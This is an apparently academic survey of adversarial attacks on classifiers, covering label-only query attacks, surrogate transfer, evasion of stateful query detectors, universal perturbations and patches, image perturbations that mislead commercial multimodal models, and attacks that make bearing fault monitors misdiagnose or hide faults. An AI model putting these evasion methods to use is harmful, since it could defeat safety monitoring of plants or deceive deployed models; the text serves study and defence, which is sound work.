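If the model returns only a label, an attacker can add random noise to copies of the input and use the share that get the desired label in place of a score. Suppose the bearing classifier labels a recording at (1.02, 0.8) an inner-ring fault, and the attacker wants the label "normal". The attacker makes many copies of the recording, changing each value by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction. The classifier labels a copy "normal" if x₁ is below 1, which happens for 40% of the copies. At (1.01, 0.8) the label is still "fault", but 45% of the noisy copies are labelled "normal", so the attacker knows that lowering x₁ helps.

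Ilyas and colleagues used such shares in place of scores. Each gradient estimate needs many shares and each share needs many queries, so the method takes a large number of queries, with a median of 2.7 million in tests on 100 images.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, took a more direct route with the Boundary Attack. It starts from an input that the model already classifies as the attacker wants, however different it is from the original, and brings it closer. For an untargeted attack the starting point is random noise, and for a targeted attack it can be any image of the target class. Each step has two parts:

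1. Move in a random direction while staying at the same distance from the original. If the label is no longer the wanted one, undo the move.
2. Otherwise take a small step towards the original, and keep it if the wanted label survives.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Close to a flat boundary, about half of the random sideways steps should keep the wanted label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It stops when its steps towards the original input approach zero.

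In untargeted tests, the Boundary Attack found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks, but larger ones on MNIST. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Brendel and colleagues ran with its default settings, must therefore have missed the smallest changes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Boundary Attack's weakness is that it ignores what rejected moves reveal about where the boundary lies.

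*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the rejected moves. The attacker first uses bisection to find a point on the boundary between "inner-ring fault" and "normal". Suppose this point is (1, 0.5) and the original recording is (1.3, 0.9), at an L2 distance of 0.5. The attacker then repeats three steps.

First, the attacker estimates which direction leads from the boundary point into the wanted class, "normal". To do this, the attacker queries the model at several points, each a small step from the boundary point in a random direction u. The attacker then averages the directions, using u if the label is "normal" and −u if it is "fault". Suppose the directions are (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the first two give "fault" and the last two "normal". The average is (−0.6, 0), so lowering x₁ leads into "normal".

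Second, the attacker jumps in that direction. The first jump is as long as the current distance to the original, 0.5, which leads to (0.5, 0.5). Each later jump is a smaller fraction of the distance. If a jump overshoots and loses the wanted label, the attacker shortens it.

Third, the attacker moves back towards the original and uses bisection to find where the label changes. The line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.3, 0.9) crosses the boundary at (1, 0.75). This point is 0.34 from the original, down from 0.5, and the smallest possible distance is 0.30.

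A targeted attack differs only in its starting point and in which labels count as a success. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump achieves smaller median changes and higher success rates than the Boundary Attack.

Bisection itself takes many queries, and *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of them. It compares two directions by testing both at the same distance instead of finding the exact boundary along each. From the recording (1.3, 0.9), moving 0.35 along (−1, 0) gives "normal", while moving 0.35 along (−0.6, −0.8) still gives "fault", so two queries are enough to show that the first direction is better.

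Label-only attacks are still far less effective than attacks that see all the scores. Suya and colleagues report that, in targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time and full-score attacks succeed close to 100% of the time. Withholding scores therefore gives some protection, at least against attackers with limited queries.

### Training a surrogate

Some attackers can't send thousands of queries about one input, or any at all, so they need a surrogate model that someone has trained. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) used the real model to label a small set of inputs and trained a surrogate on those labels. They then used the surrogate's gradients to create new inputs in directions where its output changed quickly, labelled these with the real model too, and repeated the cycle. If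 each round doubles the collection, five rounds turn 150 inputs into 4,800. After that, the attacker can compute any number of perturbations without further queries.

The designers of ZOO tested this method against their own on two small-image data sets. The table gives the success rates for both goals.

| Attack | MNIST, any error | MNIST, chosen class | CIFAR-10, any error | CIFAR-10, chosen class |
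|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, fast gradient sign | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Surrogate, Carlini–Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |

The surrogate had the same architecture as the real model, which favours the attacker, but its training started from only 150 images. The fast gradient sign method had a budget of 0.4, so it could change each pixel value by up to 40% of the brightness range. Many of the errors behind the 76.1% may therefore simply come from badly degraded images.

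### Why targeted attacks transfer less often

The targeted rates in the table are lower in every case because a targeted attack transfers only if both models put the altered input in the same wrong class, whereas an untargeted attack transfers if the real model puts it in any wrong class.

Suppose an attacker's surrogate matches the bearing classifier except that it gives "normal" a fixed score of 0.8 instead of 1. To get the recording (1.2, 0.6), an inner-ring fault, classified as an outer-ring fault, the attacker moves it to (0.89, 0.91). This works on the surrogate, where 0.91 is the highest score. The real classifier scores "normal" highest, so the perturbation fails as a targeted attack but succeeds as an untargeted one.

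An attacker can reduce the gap by building the perturbation on several surrogates at once, because a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on one model's quirks. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) traces the approach to 2017 and notes that attacks can transfer between networks with very different structures if their training data are similar. Brendel and colleagues mention success rates of up to 100% for such ensembles in some settings.

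Suya and colleagues measured how well targeted attacks transfer on ImageNet. They used four surrogates, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 100 images that all the models under attack classified correctly. Earlier studies had usually stopped targeted attacks after 40 steps or fewer. When Suya and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for each batch of five images, the success rate of the MIDI-FGSM attack on the DenseNet-201 network rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and that of SMIMI-FGSM rose from about 75% to about 85%. Untargeted attacks on ordinary networks reached success rates of nearly 100%.

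Much of the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks in older experiments therefore came from stopping the attacks too early. The remaining gap may be larger in practice than these figures suggest, because the four surrogates were trained on the same data set as the network under attack and included a smaller relative of it, DenseNet-121. With the perturbation budget halved to 8/255, the success rates of even some untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 fell below 60%.

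Without queries, the attacker also can't tell when to stop. Suya and colleagues found no reliable signal on the surrogates for choosing which step to use. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost at once, long before they reached their best results on the real model. In an untargeted test against an adversarially trained network, success peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept improving until the end.

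### When the surrogate is a poor match

Most transfer experiments give the attacker the same training data as the defender. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested transfer without this assumption in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. DUMB stands for the source of the data set, the model architecture and the balance of the classes. Each can match or differ between the surrogate and the real model, which gives eight cases.

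Alecci and colleagues trained models on three tasks, which were telling bicycles from motorcycles, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected 10,000 pictures each from Bing and Google. On each source's pictures they trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11) at four levels of balance, from equal classes to a ratio of 20 to 80, which made 24 models per task. They built seven kinds of attack on every model and tested them on that model and all the others.

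Architecture mattered most. Attacks did better in all four cases where the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if the pictures came from a different search engine or the class balance was different. When the architecture differed, most attacks nearly failed. These results are more pessimistic than those of Suya and colleagues, probably because each attack in the DUMB study used a single surrogate and most weren't designed to transfer. TI-FGSM, the only one that was, usually did best of the seven.

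The failures occurred even though Alecci and colleagues allowed large changes, which left an average similarity score of only 0.4, where 1 means identical pictures. They also tried six alterations that involve no model, such as blurring the picture or placing a black square over part of it. In 336 comparisons per task, these alterations beat the gradient-based attacks 79, 81 and 101 times, mostly when the architecture didn't match. An attacker who knows little about the model may therefore gain little from an elaborate method.

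The evidence about data sources is weaker. The statistical test compared attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the opposite direction, so both groups had mismatched data. The same people had also cleaned both collections in the same way. The data would differ much more for an attacker who has recordings from a laboratory bearing and wants to fool a monitor on a plant's pump.

At a class ratio of 20 to 80, it was much easier to make an example of the rare class look like the common one than the reverse. Faults are rare in most plants, so if this result carried over to fault detection, hiding a fault would be easier than causing a false alarm. However, the experiments covered only images and pairs of classes, and Alecci and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to more classes.

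### Combining surrogates with queries

An attacker who has both surrogate models and query access can use the surrogates to need fewer queries. One way is to build a perturbation on the surrogates, try it on the target model, and start a query attack only if the perturbation fails.

Suya and colleagues used this idea to check a published comparison. A method called ODS-RGF, which draws its search directions from surrogates, had beaten the Square Attack, which had none. They gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates, with these results:

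| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF with surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with surrogates | 100% | 117 |

When both attacks had the same access, the older one needed less than a tenth of the queries. The original comparison had not separated the benefit of the new algorithm from the benefit of having surrogate models.

The average of 117 depends on how often the first attempt transfers. With poorly matched surrogates, more inputs would need the full query attack, and the average would rise back towards 2,317.

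### What a query costs

Query counts are easier to interpret when converted to time and money. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that the image service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. A year later, Chen and colleagues, who designed HopSkipJump, reported that Google allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At these rates, the median targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues would cost about $22 and take six minutes if the service returned all scores, but about $6,500 and 25 hours if it returned only labels. The targeted Square Attack would cost less than a dollar.

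On a bearing monitor that classifies about six windows a second, 11,550 queries would take 33 minutes, and 2.7 million would take more than five days. An attack on a vibration window might need fewer queries than one on an image, because the window has far fewer values. But the monitor would have to accept the attacker's windows in place of the real signal the whole time.

Suya and colleagues compared two untargeted label-only attacks on Inception-v3. The one that chooses each query using a computationally intensive statistical model of earlier answers succeeded more often when queries were few. RayS, a simpler search, succeeded more often in the same computing time. The better choice depends on whether the attacker is paying a service for each answer or has the model on their own hardware.

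All these figures count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this is a mistake for security systems. A query that a malware or content filter classifies as harmless has almost no consequences for the attacker, but one classified as harmful may lead to a suspended account.

The bearing classifier shows how much this can change an attacker's choice. The earlier bisection between a healthy recording at x₁ = 0.6 and a faulty one at 1.3 took five queries to locate the boundary to within 0.022. Three of them returned "fault", and each of those could have set off the alarm on a live monitor. An attacker who instead starts at 0.6 and raises x₁ by 0.022 at a time needs 19 queries for the same precision, but only the last returns "fault". The second method therefore takes almost four times as many queries, the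 usual measure of an attack's effort, but risks only a third as many alarms.

HopSkipJump does poorly by this standard, because about half of its test points around the boundary fall on the wrong side. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several label-only attacks to make fewer of these harmful queries. The changes reduced their number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but often greatly increased the total number of queries.

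### Detecting an attack from its queries

A defender can also look for signs of a query attack, in which the attacker sends many slightly different versions of one input. Ordinary users rarely do this. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2020) describes a detector that stores past queries and checks whether new ones are suspiciously similar to them. Such a detector can raise an alarm long before the attacker has a working adversarial example.

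The same paper introduces a way around it, called query blinding. The attacker transforms each query so that it no longer resembles the previous ones, then uses the model's output to infer what it would have returned for the original query. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts if the detector examines each account separately.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that first sends queries to find out how similar two inputs can be before the detector reacts, then adjusts its step sizes to keep its queries just different enough to avoid detection. This raised success rates against several recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%.

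Setting the limit could be harder on a machine monitor than on an image service. A pump that runs steadily produces recordings with similar features for hours, so a detector that compares those features might raise false alarms during normal operation. Such a detector also offers no protection against a pure transfer attack, which sends only one altered input to the real model.

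## Experiments with universal perturbations

The attacks in the last two sections compute a new perturbation for every input. A universal perturbation is reused across inputs, and researchers usually judge it by its fooling rate, the share of new inputs whose predicted class changes when the perturbation is added.

### Building a perturbation one input at a time

The original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with v = 0 and goes through a sample of inputs. If v already changes the prediction for an input, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that takes the input across the decision boundary, adds that change to v and projects the result back into the budget. It makes further passes until v fools the desired share of the sample.

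This example uses the three bearing recordings from earlier, limits the perturbation's L-infinity norm to 0.45, and goes 0.01 past the boundary at each step.

| Recording | With the current v | Smallest extra change | New v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0.9) | (1.3, 0.9) | (−0.21, +0.21) | (−0.21, +0.21) |
| (0.8, 1.2) | (0.59, 1.41) | (0, −0.42) | (−0.21, −0.21) |
| (1.4, 1.1) | (1.19, 0.89) | (−0.20, 0) | (−0.41, −0.21) |

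One pass is enough, because the final v makes all three recordings look "normal". With a budget of 0.35, the projection would have trimmed −0.41 to −0.35. The third recording would then have had x₁ = 1.05 and set off the alarm. Further passes wouldn't help, since no perturbation that small makes all three look "normal".

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on six ImageNet networks with an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0–255 brightness scale, or about 0.039 on a 0–1 scale. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 images, ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. The table gives each perturbation's fooling rate on the network they used to compute it and on the other five.

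| Computed on | That network | Other five, average | Other five, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 50.4% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 49.9% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 47.1% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

The average fooling rate is 84% on the network used to compute the perturbation and 52% on the others. All six networks were trained on ImageNet, so the perturbations could transfer less well to a model trained on different data.

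The perturbations caused most images to be classified under a few "dominant" labels, which nobody had chosen in advance. The same happens in the bearing example, where the algorithm first makes the inner-ring fault look like an outer-ring fault but ends with every recording labelled "normal".

With only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the algorithm still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. These results may be hard to reproduce. In a comparison of transfer between networks, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported figures for the original algorithm of 55% on GoogLeNet with 10,000 images and 16% with 500 (*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*).

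### Raising the average loss

Most later methods drop the search for individual boundary crossings and maximise the average loss over the sample:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/n) · Σ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the model's own prediction for the unaltered input. This is projected gradient descent with one shared δ, and each step uses the average gradient over a batch of inputs.

When gradients are averaged, effects that point in opposite directions for different inputs cancel. For the three bearing recordings, the average gradient at δ = 0 is (−0.30, −0.004). The second component is almost zero because raising x₂ helps disguise the two inner-ring faults but makes the outer-ring fault more obvious. Both components are negative, so a single step of 0.41 lowers both values and hides all three faults.

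Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared attacks on five ImageNet networks, with full access and a budget of 10/255. The average fooling rate was 82.5% for the original algorithm, 92.9% for a 2020 method and 95.9% for their own. Before updating δ on each batch, their method makes the attack harder by slightly adjusting first the network's parameters and then the images to increase the network's confidence in its predictions. A perturbation that still works under these conditions should depend less on the details of one network or one set of images.

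The benefit is largest when the attacker has little data. With 500 images, the original algorithm fooled VGG-16 on 27% of new images, plain averaging on 73% and the new method on 97%. The new method's perturbations also transfer better to networks they were not computed on, with an average fooling rate of 64%, compared with 40% for the original algorithm in the same tests. The new method took 2 hours and 21 minutes to compute one perturbation on VGG-16, about five times as long as plain averaging.

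The formula doesn't depend on the input being an image. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies it to neural networks that decode communication signals. The paper also describes a non-iterative shortcut that derives a common direction from the gradients at many received signals.

### Generators and attacks without data

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation. The generator turns a fixed random pattern into a perturbation, which is scaled to fit the budget and added to a batch of images. It learns from the attacked network's errors on those images. At the budget of 10/255, the perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images and VGG-19 on 80.1%, slightly more than the original algorithm. With an L2 budget, the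 generator did better on both VGG networks but worse on ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%).

Other methods need no images. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) looked for a perturbation that makes the outputs of the network's internal layers as large as possible, to drown out what a real image would produce. The perturbation fooled VGG-16 on only 47% of images.

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) raised this to 96%, with an average of 90% over five networks. The method exploits patterns that the network already recognises in an unfinished perturbation. In one example, the network labelled the whole perturbation as a safe, but parts of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot. The method adds random noise to the perturbation, cuts out pieces, enlarges them and uses them in place of photographs.

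These perturbations fooled other networks on an average of 70% of images, compared with the 64% that Zhang, Xu and colleagues reached with 10,000 real images on the same five architectures at the same budget. So an attacker may not need the defender's data, but they still need the parameters of some similar network. Lee and colleagues also chose their method's settings using ImageNet's training images. Someone with no data from a plant couldn't tune the method to its sensors this way.

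### Universal perturbations with a chosen target

The same methods can target one chosen class by lowering the loss for that label, as in individual targeted attacks. Poursaeed and colleagues produced the first effective targeted universal perturbations for ImageNet. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports that their success rate averaged 52.0% over ten target classes, while its own method reached 66.6% at the same perturbation budget. Random perturbations almost never produce a chosen class; they did so on less than 1% of images in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019).

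*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz et al., 2020) helps to explain why one pattern can push so many images into the same class. The paper compares a network's scores for an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two together. With a targeted universal perturbation, the combined scores closely followed the perturbation's scores and had almost no correlation with the image's. In effect, the perturbation acted as the object and the image as noise. With perturbations made for a single image, the combined scores mostly followed the image's, even though the predicted class changed.

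If the photograph is only background to the perturbation, almost any photograph can be used to compute the perturbation. Zhang, Benz and colleagues therefore computed targeted perturbations from unrelated images, and report success comparable to that of methods that use the original training data.

An attacker may also want to leave some classes alone. *CD-UAP* (2020), by the same four researchers, presents a perturbation that causes errors only in chosen classes and has little effect on the rest. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a perturbation moves inputs from one or several chosen classes into one target class. Such a perturbation could make a bearing monitor label all nine faults "normal". The attack gets harder with each class it has to cover. Similarity between classes also matters. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) found it easier to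 make a classifier mistake one dog breed for another than perfume for a padlock.

### How much success universality costs

When the attacker knows the model and accepts any wrong label, a universal perturbation works almost as often as perturbations made for individual images. Carlini and Wagner's individual attacks succeeded on every ImageNet image they tested, with an average change of 0.004. The universal budget was 0.039, almost ten times as large, so individual attacks with that budget should succeed on nearly every image. The best universal perturbation succeeded on about 96%. The gap is much wider when the attacker chooses the target class. Individual attacks needed an average change of 0.01 even for the hardest class, while a universal perturbation with about four times that budget succeeded on about two-thirds of images.

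Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, measured the difference on commercial models that describe images. They had no access to these models' internals, so they built the perturbations on public image models. For each of 100 target pictures, they built a perturbation using 20 photographs and tested whether it made the commercial models describe 30 new photographs as if they showed the target. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

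| Perturbation | Tested on | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The image it was made for | 93.0% | 85.4% | 18.0% |
| Individual | New images | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Universal | Images used to build it | 85.5% | 75.5% | 25.0% |
| Universal | New images | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

If an attacker can compute a new perturbation for each image, the relevant comparison is between the first and last rows. On GPT-4o, universal perturbations do 31 percentage points worse than individual ones. If the attacker can't compute one for each image, the relevant comparison is between the second and last rows, because individual perturbations are almost useless on images other than the ones they were computed for.

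The universal attack on GPT-4o worked much better on new images when the perturbation was built from more photographs. With two photographs, it succeeded on 95% of the images it was built on but only 9% of new ones. With 20, it succeeded on 85.5% and 61.7%, respectively. A high success rate on the attacker's own sample is therefore not enough to show that a perturbation is universal.

Lu and colleagues also set a low threshold for success. The model's description had to score above 0.3 for similarity to the target's description, where 1 is a perfect match. On new images, GPT-4o's description contained at least one of the target's three keywords in 52% of cases and all three in only 10%. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table.

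A universal attack can beat individual ones when the surrogate is a poor match for the target model. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used only the class names, public images and CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text. With their universal perturbation, ImageNet networks classified an average of 69.7% of images as "hen". The best individual attack they tested reached 65.3% with a surrogate trained on ImageNet, but only 11.2% with CLIP. The best possible individual attack is still at least as good as the best universal one, but the individual attacks in this test probably relied on details of the surrogate that other models didn't share.

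That comparison used a budget of 32/255, which makes most of the perturbations visible. Results on commercial models were also inconsistent. Xu and colleagues reported success rates of up to 80% on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, but Lu and colleagues measured 17.9% for the same method on GPT-4o. "Hen" may be an unusually easy target.

### Adversarial patches

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané et al., 2017) keeps the attacker's goal but changes the perturbation budget. The attacker may alter a small area of the image in any way but must leave the rest alone. Anyone can print the resulting patch and place it in front of a camera. The patch is universal because it has to work in any scene, and targeted because it has to make the classifier output one chosen class.

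They looked for the patch p that maximises

average of log P(t | A(p, x, l, r)),

where t is the target class and A pastes the patch into image x at location l, after a rotation and change of size r. The average runs over random images, locations and transformations, so the patch can't rely on any particular background or position.

In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the VGG-16 network classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A same-sized picture of a real toaster was much less effective. They suggest that a network trained to give one label per image learns to detect the most conspicuous object, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

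The printed patch was weaker against a model that wasn't used to compute it. It had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. The paper also advises keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright.

The L-infinity norm is a poor measure of patch attacks, because a patch may change a pixel from black to white. A defence that withstands changes of 8/255 across the whole image therefore gives no guarantee against a sticker. The equivalent for a vibration monitor would be a short, strong burst. A burst that replaced 5% of a window would cover about 100 readings and last less than a hundredth of a second. People might notice a patch or a burst, but many systems run without anyone checking each input. Brown and colleagues also point out that someone who sees a sticker may take it for art.

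### What an attacker gains

The main advantage of a universal perturbation is that the attacker can do all the computing beforehand. *CIVA* (2026) describes an attack on agents that act on camera images. The attack computes one perturbation from stored images and then adds it to every frame. The slowest method above takes about two hours on VGG-16, but the attacker has to run it only once, however many inputs they alter later.

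The attacker also doesn't have to see the input, because a universal perturbation is ready before the window begins. An individual perturbation depends on the whole window, so with a live signal the attacker can't compute it until the last of the 2,048 readings has arrived. By then it is too late to change the first 2,047, unless the attacker can delay the signal.

Finally, universal attacks are easy to share. Brown and colleagues note that others could download a patch and print it without understanding how it works, and the strings that got malware past the Cylance antivirus program could be reused in the same way. The reference list of *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* also includes universal attacks on speech and text. For language models, "universal" describes one text that works across many requests.

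The attacker still needs a way to alter the input. Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, assume an attacker who knows only what task the model performs but has malware or a hidden circuit in the device that runs it. The malware or circuit adds a stored perturbation to each image. Someone with that much control could perhaps overwrite the model's answer directly. The perturbation's advantage would be stealth, since the model stays unchanged and a detector that checks images as they arrive from the camera would find nothing wrong.

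### Timing and detection

A fixed pattern has to line up with the input. An attacker who edits stored windows knows where each window starts, but an attacker who adds vibration to a running machine usually doesn't. Suppose the gradient in the earlier sum over 2,048 readings changes sign from each reading to the next. A matching perturbation alternates between +0.01 and −0.01. If it arrives one reading late (1/12,000 of a second), almost every contribution has the wrong sign, and the perturbation makes the model more confident in the correct answer.

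The remedy is to include random shifts in the average when computing the perturbation, as Brown and colleagues did with the position of their patch. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* does this for rotations, shifts and changes of scale in images. This remedy would fail in the alternating example, because the gradients for odd and even shifts cancel. Real signals are probably less extreme, but a perturbation that has to work at every shift can't depend on exact timing, so it may need a larger budget.

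Reusing a universal perturbation also makes it easier to detect. A defender who has a copy can multiply each reading by the matching value of the pattern and add up the results. In an invented example, each value of the pattern is ±0.01, and the 2,048 readings in a window vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a clean window, the sum is typically about 0.045 in size. The perturbation adds 2,048 × 0.01², or about 0.2, which stands out clearly even in a single window.

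This works only for patterns the defender already has. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five perturbations for one network by changing the order of the images, and no two had a similarity above 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. In the example, a new pattern with that similarity would add at most 0.02 to the defender's sum, less than the normal variation. A generator can also produce new perturbations from new random patterns. An attacker who expects a blocklist can therefore prepare replacements, but once the defender gets a copy of a shared pattern, the defender can block it for everyone who uses it.

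Training the model on known perturbations helps only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images altered with ten universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. It rose to 80.0% after a second round, and further rounds brought no improvement.

Cleaning the input seems to work better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested their perturbations against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. The average fooling rate was 39.7%. Two weaker attacks both reached 37.8%, so the cleaning itself may have changed many of the labels. JPEG compression was far less effective and left a fooling rate of 80.1%. None of these tests used perturbations designed to survive the cleaning, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

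## Experiments on industrial monitoring data

Researchers first used photographs to develop most of the attacks in the last three sections, then tried similar ones on vibration recordings, a simulated chemical plant and water systems. In the bearing experiments, attackers could usually change the diagnosis but seldom made a damaged bearing look healthy. In the water system experiments, attackers who replaced a few of the reported readings hid most anomalies.

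### Raw vibration readings

Chen and Yan attacked their six bearing networks with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and projected gradient descent, which takes many. They had full access to each network and computed a new perturbation for every window. The table gives the mean success rates.

| Network | One step, any error | Many steps, any error | One step, chosen class | Many steps, chosen class |
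|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 97.5% | 99.9% | 15.85% | 29.55% |
| LeNet | 79.95% | 99.95% | 0.05% | 9.95% |
| DRN | 92.25% | 95.2% | 20.3% | 31.25% |
| AlexNet | 65.8% | 96.4% | 12.75% | 96.5% |
| CNN1d | 85.55% | 94.25% | 19.45% | 0% |
| BiLSTM | 81.45% | 92.15% | 1.35% | 5.45% |

Multi-step untargeted attacks succeeded on 92% to 99.95% of windows. Multi-step targeted attacks succeeded on 96.5% of windows against AlexNet, but on at most 31% against the other five networks. Carlini and Wagner could reach any target on undefended image classifiers, so the gap may be due more to the attack than to the networks. The CNN1d results support this suspicion, because a multi-step attack that worked properly would do at least as well as a single-step one. On CNN1d, the multi-step attack never produced the target class, while a single step did so on 19.45% of windows with about a fifth of the noise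 energy.

The size of the perturbations also differed. Chen and Yan measure it on a logarithmic "cost" scale, where a lower figure means a larger perturbation. Against WDCNN, the one-step perturbation had a cost of 1.72, or about 2% of the signal's energy, and the multi-step perturbation had a cost of 0.73, or about 19%. The multi-step attack succeeded slightly more often but used almost ten times as much energy. Against DRN, the multi-step perturbation had 25% of the signal's energy when the attacker aimed for any error and only 4% when the attacker aimed for a chosen class, so the table doesn't compare the two goals at equal strength.

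Even a perturbation with 2% of the signal energy may be a large disturbance. The networks received readings scaled to between 0 and 1, and it's unclear from the paper whether the energy calculation used the scaled readings. If it did, most of the "signal energy" may come from the constant offset that scaling adds. As an invented example, suppose the scaled readings vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The energy per reading is then 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26, of which the vibration contributes only 0.01. A perturbation with 2% of the total would have half the vibration's energy, and one with 19% would have nearly five times the vibration's energy. An engineer who plotted such a window would probably see that something was wrong. Chen and Yan conclude that attackers can succeed "without being discovered", but they didn't test whether engineers or automatic detectors would notice the attacks.

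Most of the wrong answers in the untargeted attacks fell into a few fault classes, such as the larger ball faults and the 0.021-inch faults of the inner and outer rings, so the alarm would still sound. Chen and Yan expect attacks to rarely succeed in passing a fault off as "normal", because healthy windows look different from some of the faulty ones, while one fault is easy to disguise as another. They don't report a separate rate for faults classified as "normal".

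The five networks that resisted the targeted attacks all normalised their data, but AlexNet did not. Chen and Yan therefore placed a normalisation layer in front of AlexNet. The layer subtracts the mean of a batch of inputs, divides by the standard deviation, and rescales the result with two learned parameters. Both attacks then succeeded less often against AlexNet, and removing normalisation from the other networks made them easier to attack. However, the five normalised networks still gave a wrong answer on at least 92% of windows when any error counted as a success for the attack. Chen and Yan didn't test the new layer against an adaptive attack, and the odd CNN1d result suggests that normalisation may have hindered the attacks' gradient search without removing the harmful perturbations.

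### Features extracted from vibration

Many monitoring systems reduce a recording to a few summary numbers before classifying it. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021) attacked such classifiers in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*. Condition-based maintenance means repairing a machine when measurements show a need, instead of on a fixed schedule. The study again used the Case Western bearing recordings, cut into tenth-of-a-second windows. A program computed twelve features from each window, such as the peak, the average size of the vibration and its strongest frequency. The four classes were ball fault, inner-ring fault, outer-ring fault and normal.

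In this gray-box attack, the attacker knew the features and had similar data but didn't know which algorithm the plant used. The attacker used a neural network as a surrogate and applied the fast gradient sign method to it, changing each feature by up to 0.05. The features appear to be standardised, in which case this is about 5% of a feature's normal spread. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi then tested seven other classifiers on the altered features and measured their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

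Quadratic discriminant analysis, a statistical classifier, fell from 0.96 to 0.52. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell from 1 to 0.83. A classifier that compares each window with its nearest neighbours in the training data stayed at 0.99. The damage from the same altered inputs therefore depended on the choice of algorithm, which the attacker couldn't see.

The study also reports which errors occurred in three of the classifiers at a budget of 0.03:

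| Classifier | Healthy windows labelled faulty | Faulty windows labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 498 of 658 | 3 of 3,693 |
| Small neural network | 0 of 658 | 4 of 3,693 |
| Decision tree | 0 of 672 | 1 of 3,679 |

Under attack, the random forest raised false alarms on three-quarters of the healthy windows, but all three models still flagged almost every fault. This is the best evidence here that hiding a bearing fault is harder than causing another error. The evidence is limited because the attack did not target the "normal" class, and a targeted attack with a larger budget might have hidden many more faults.

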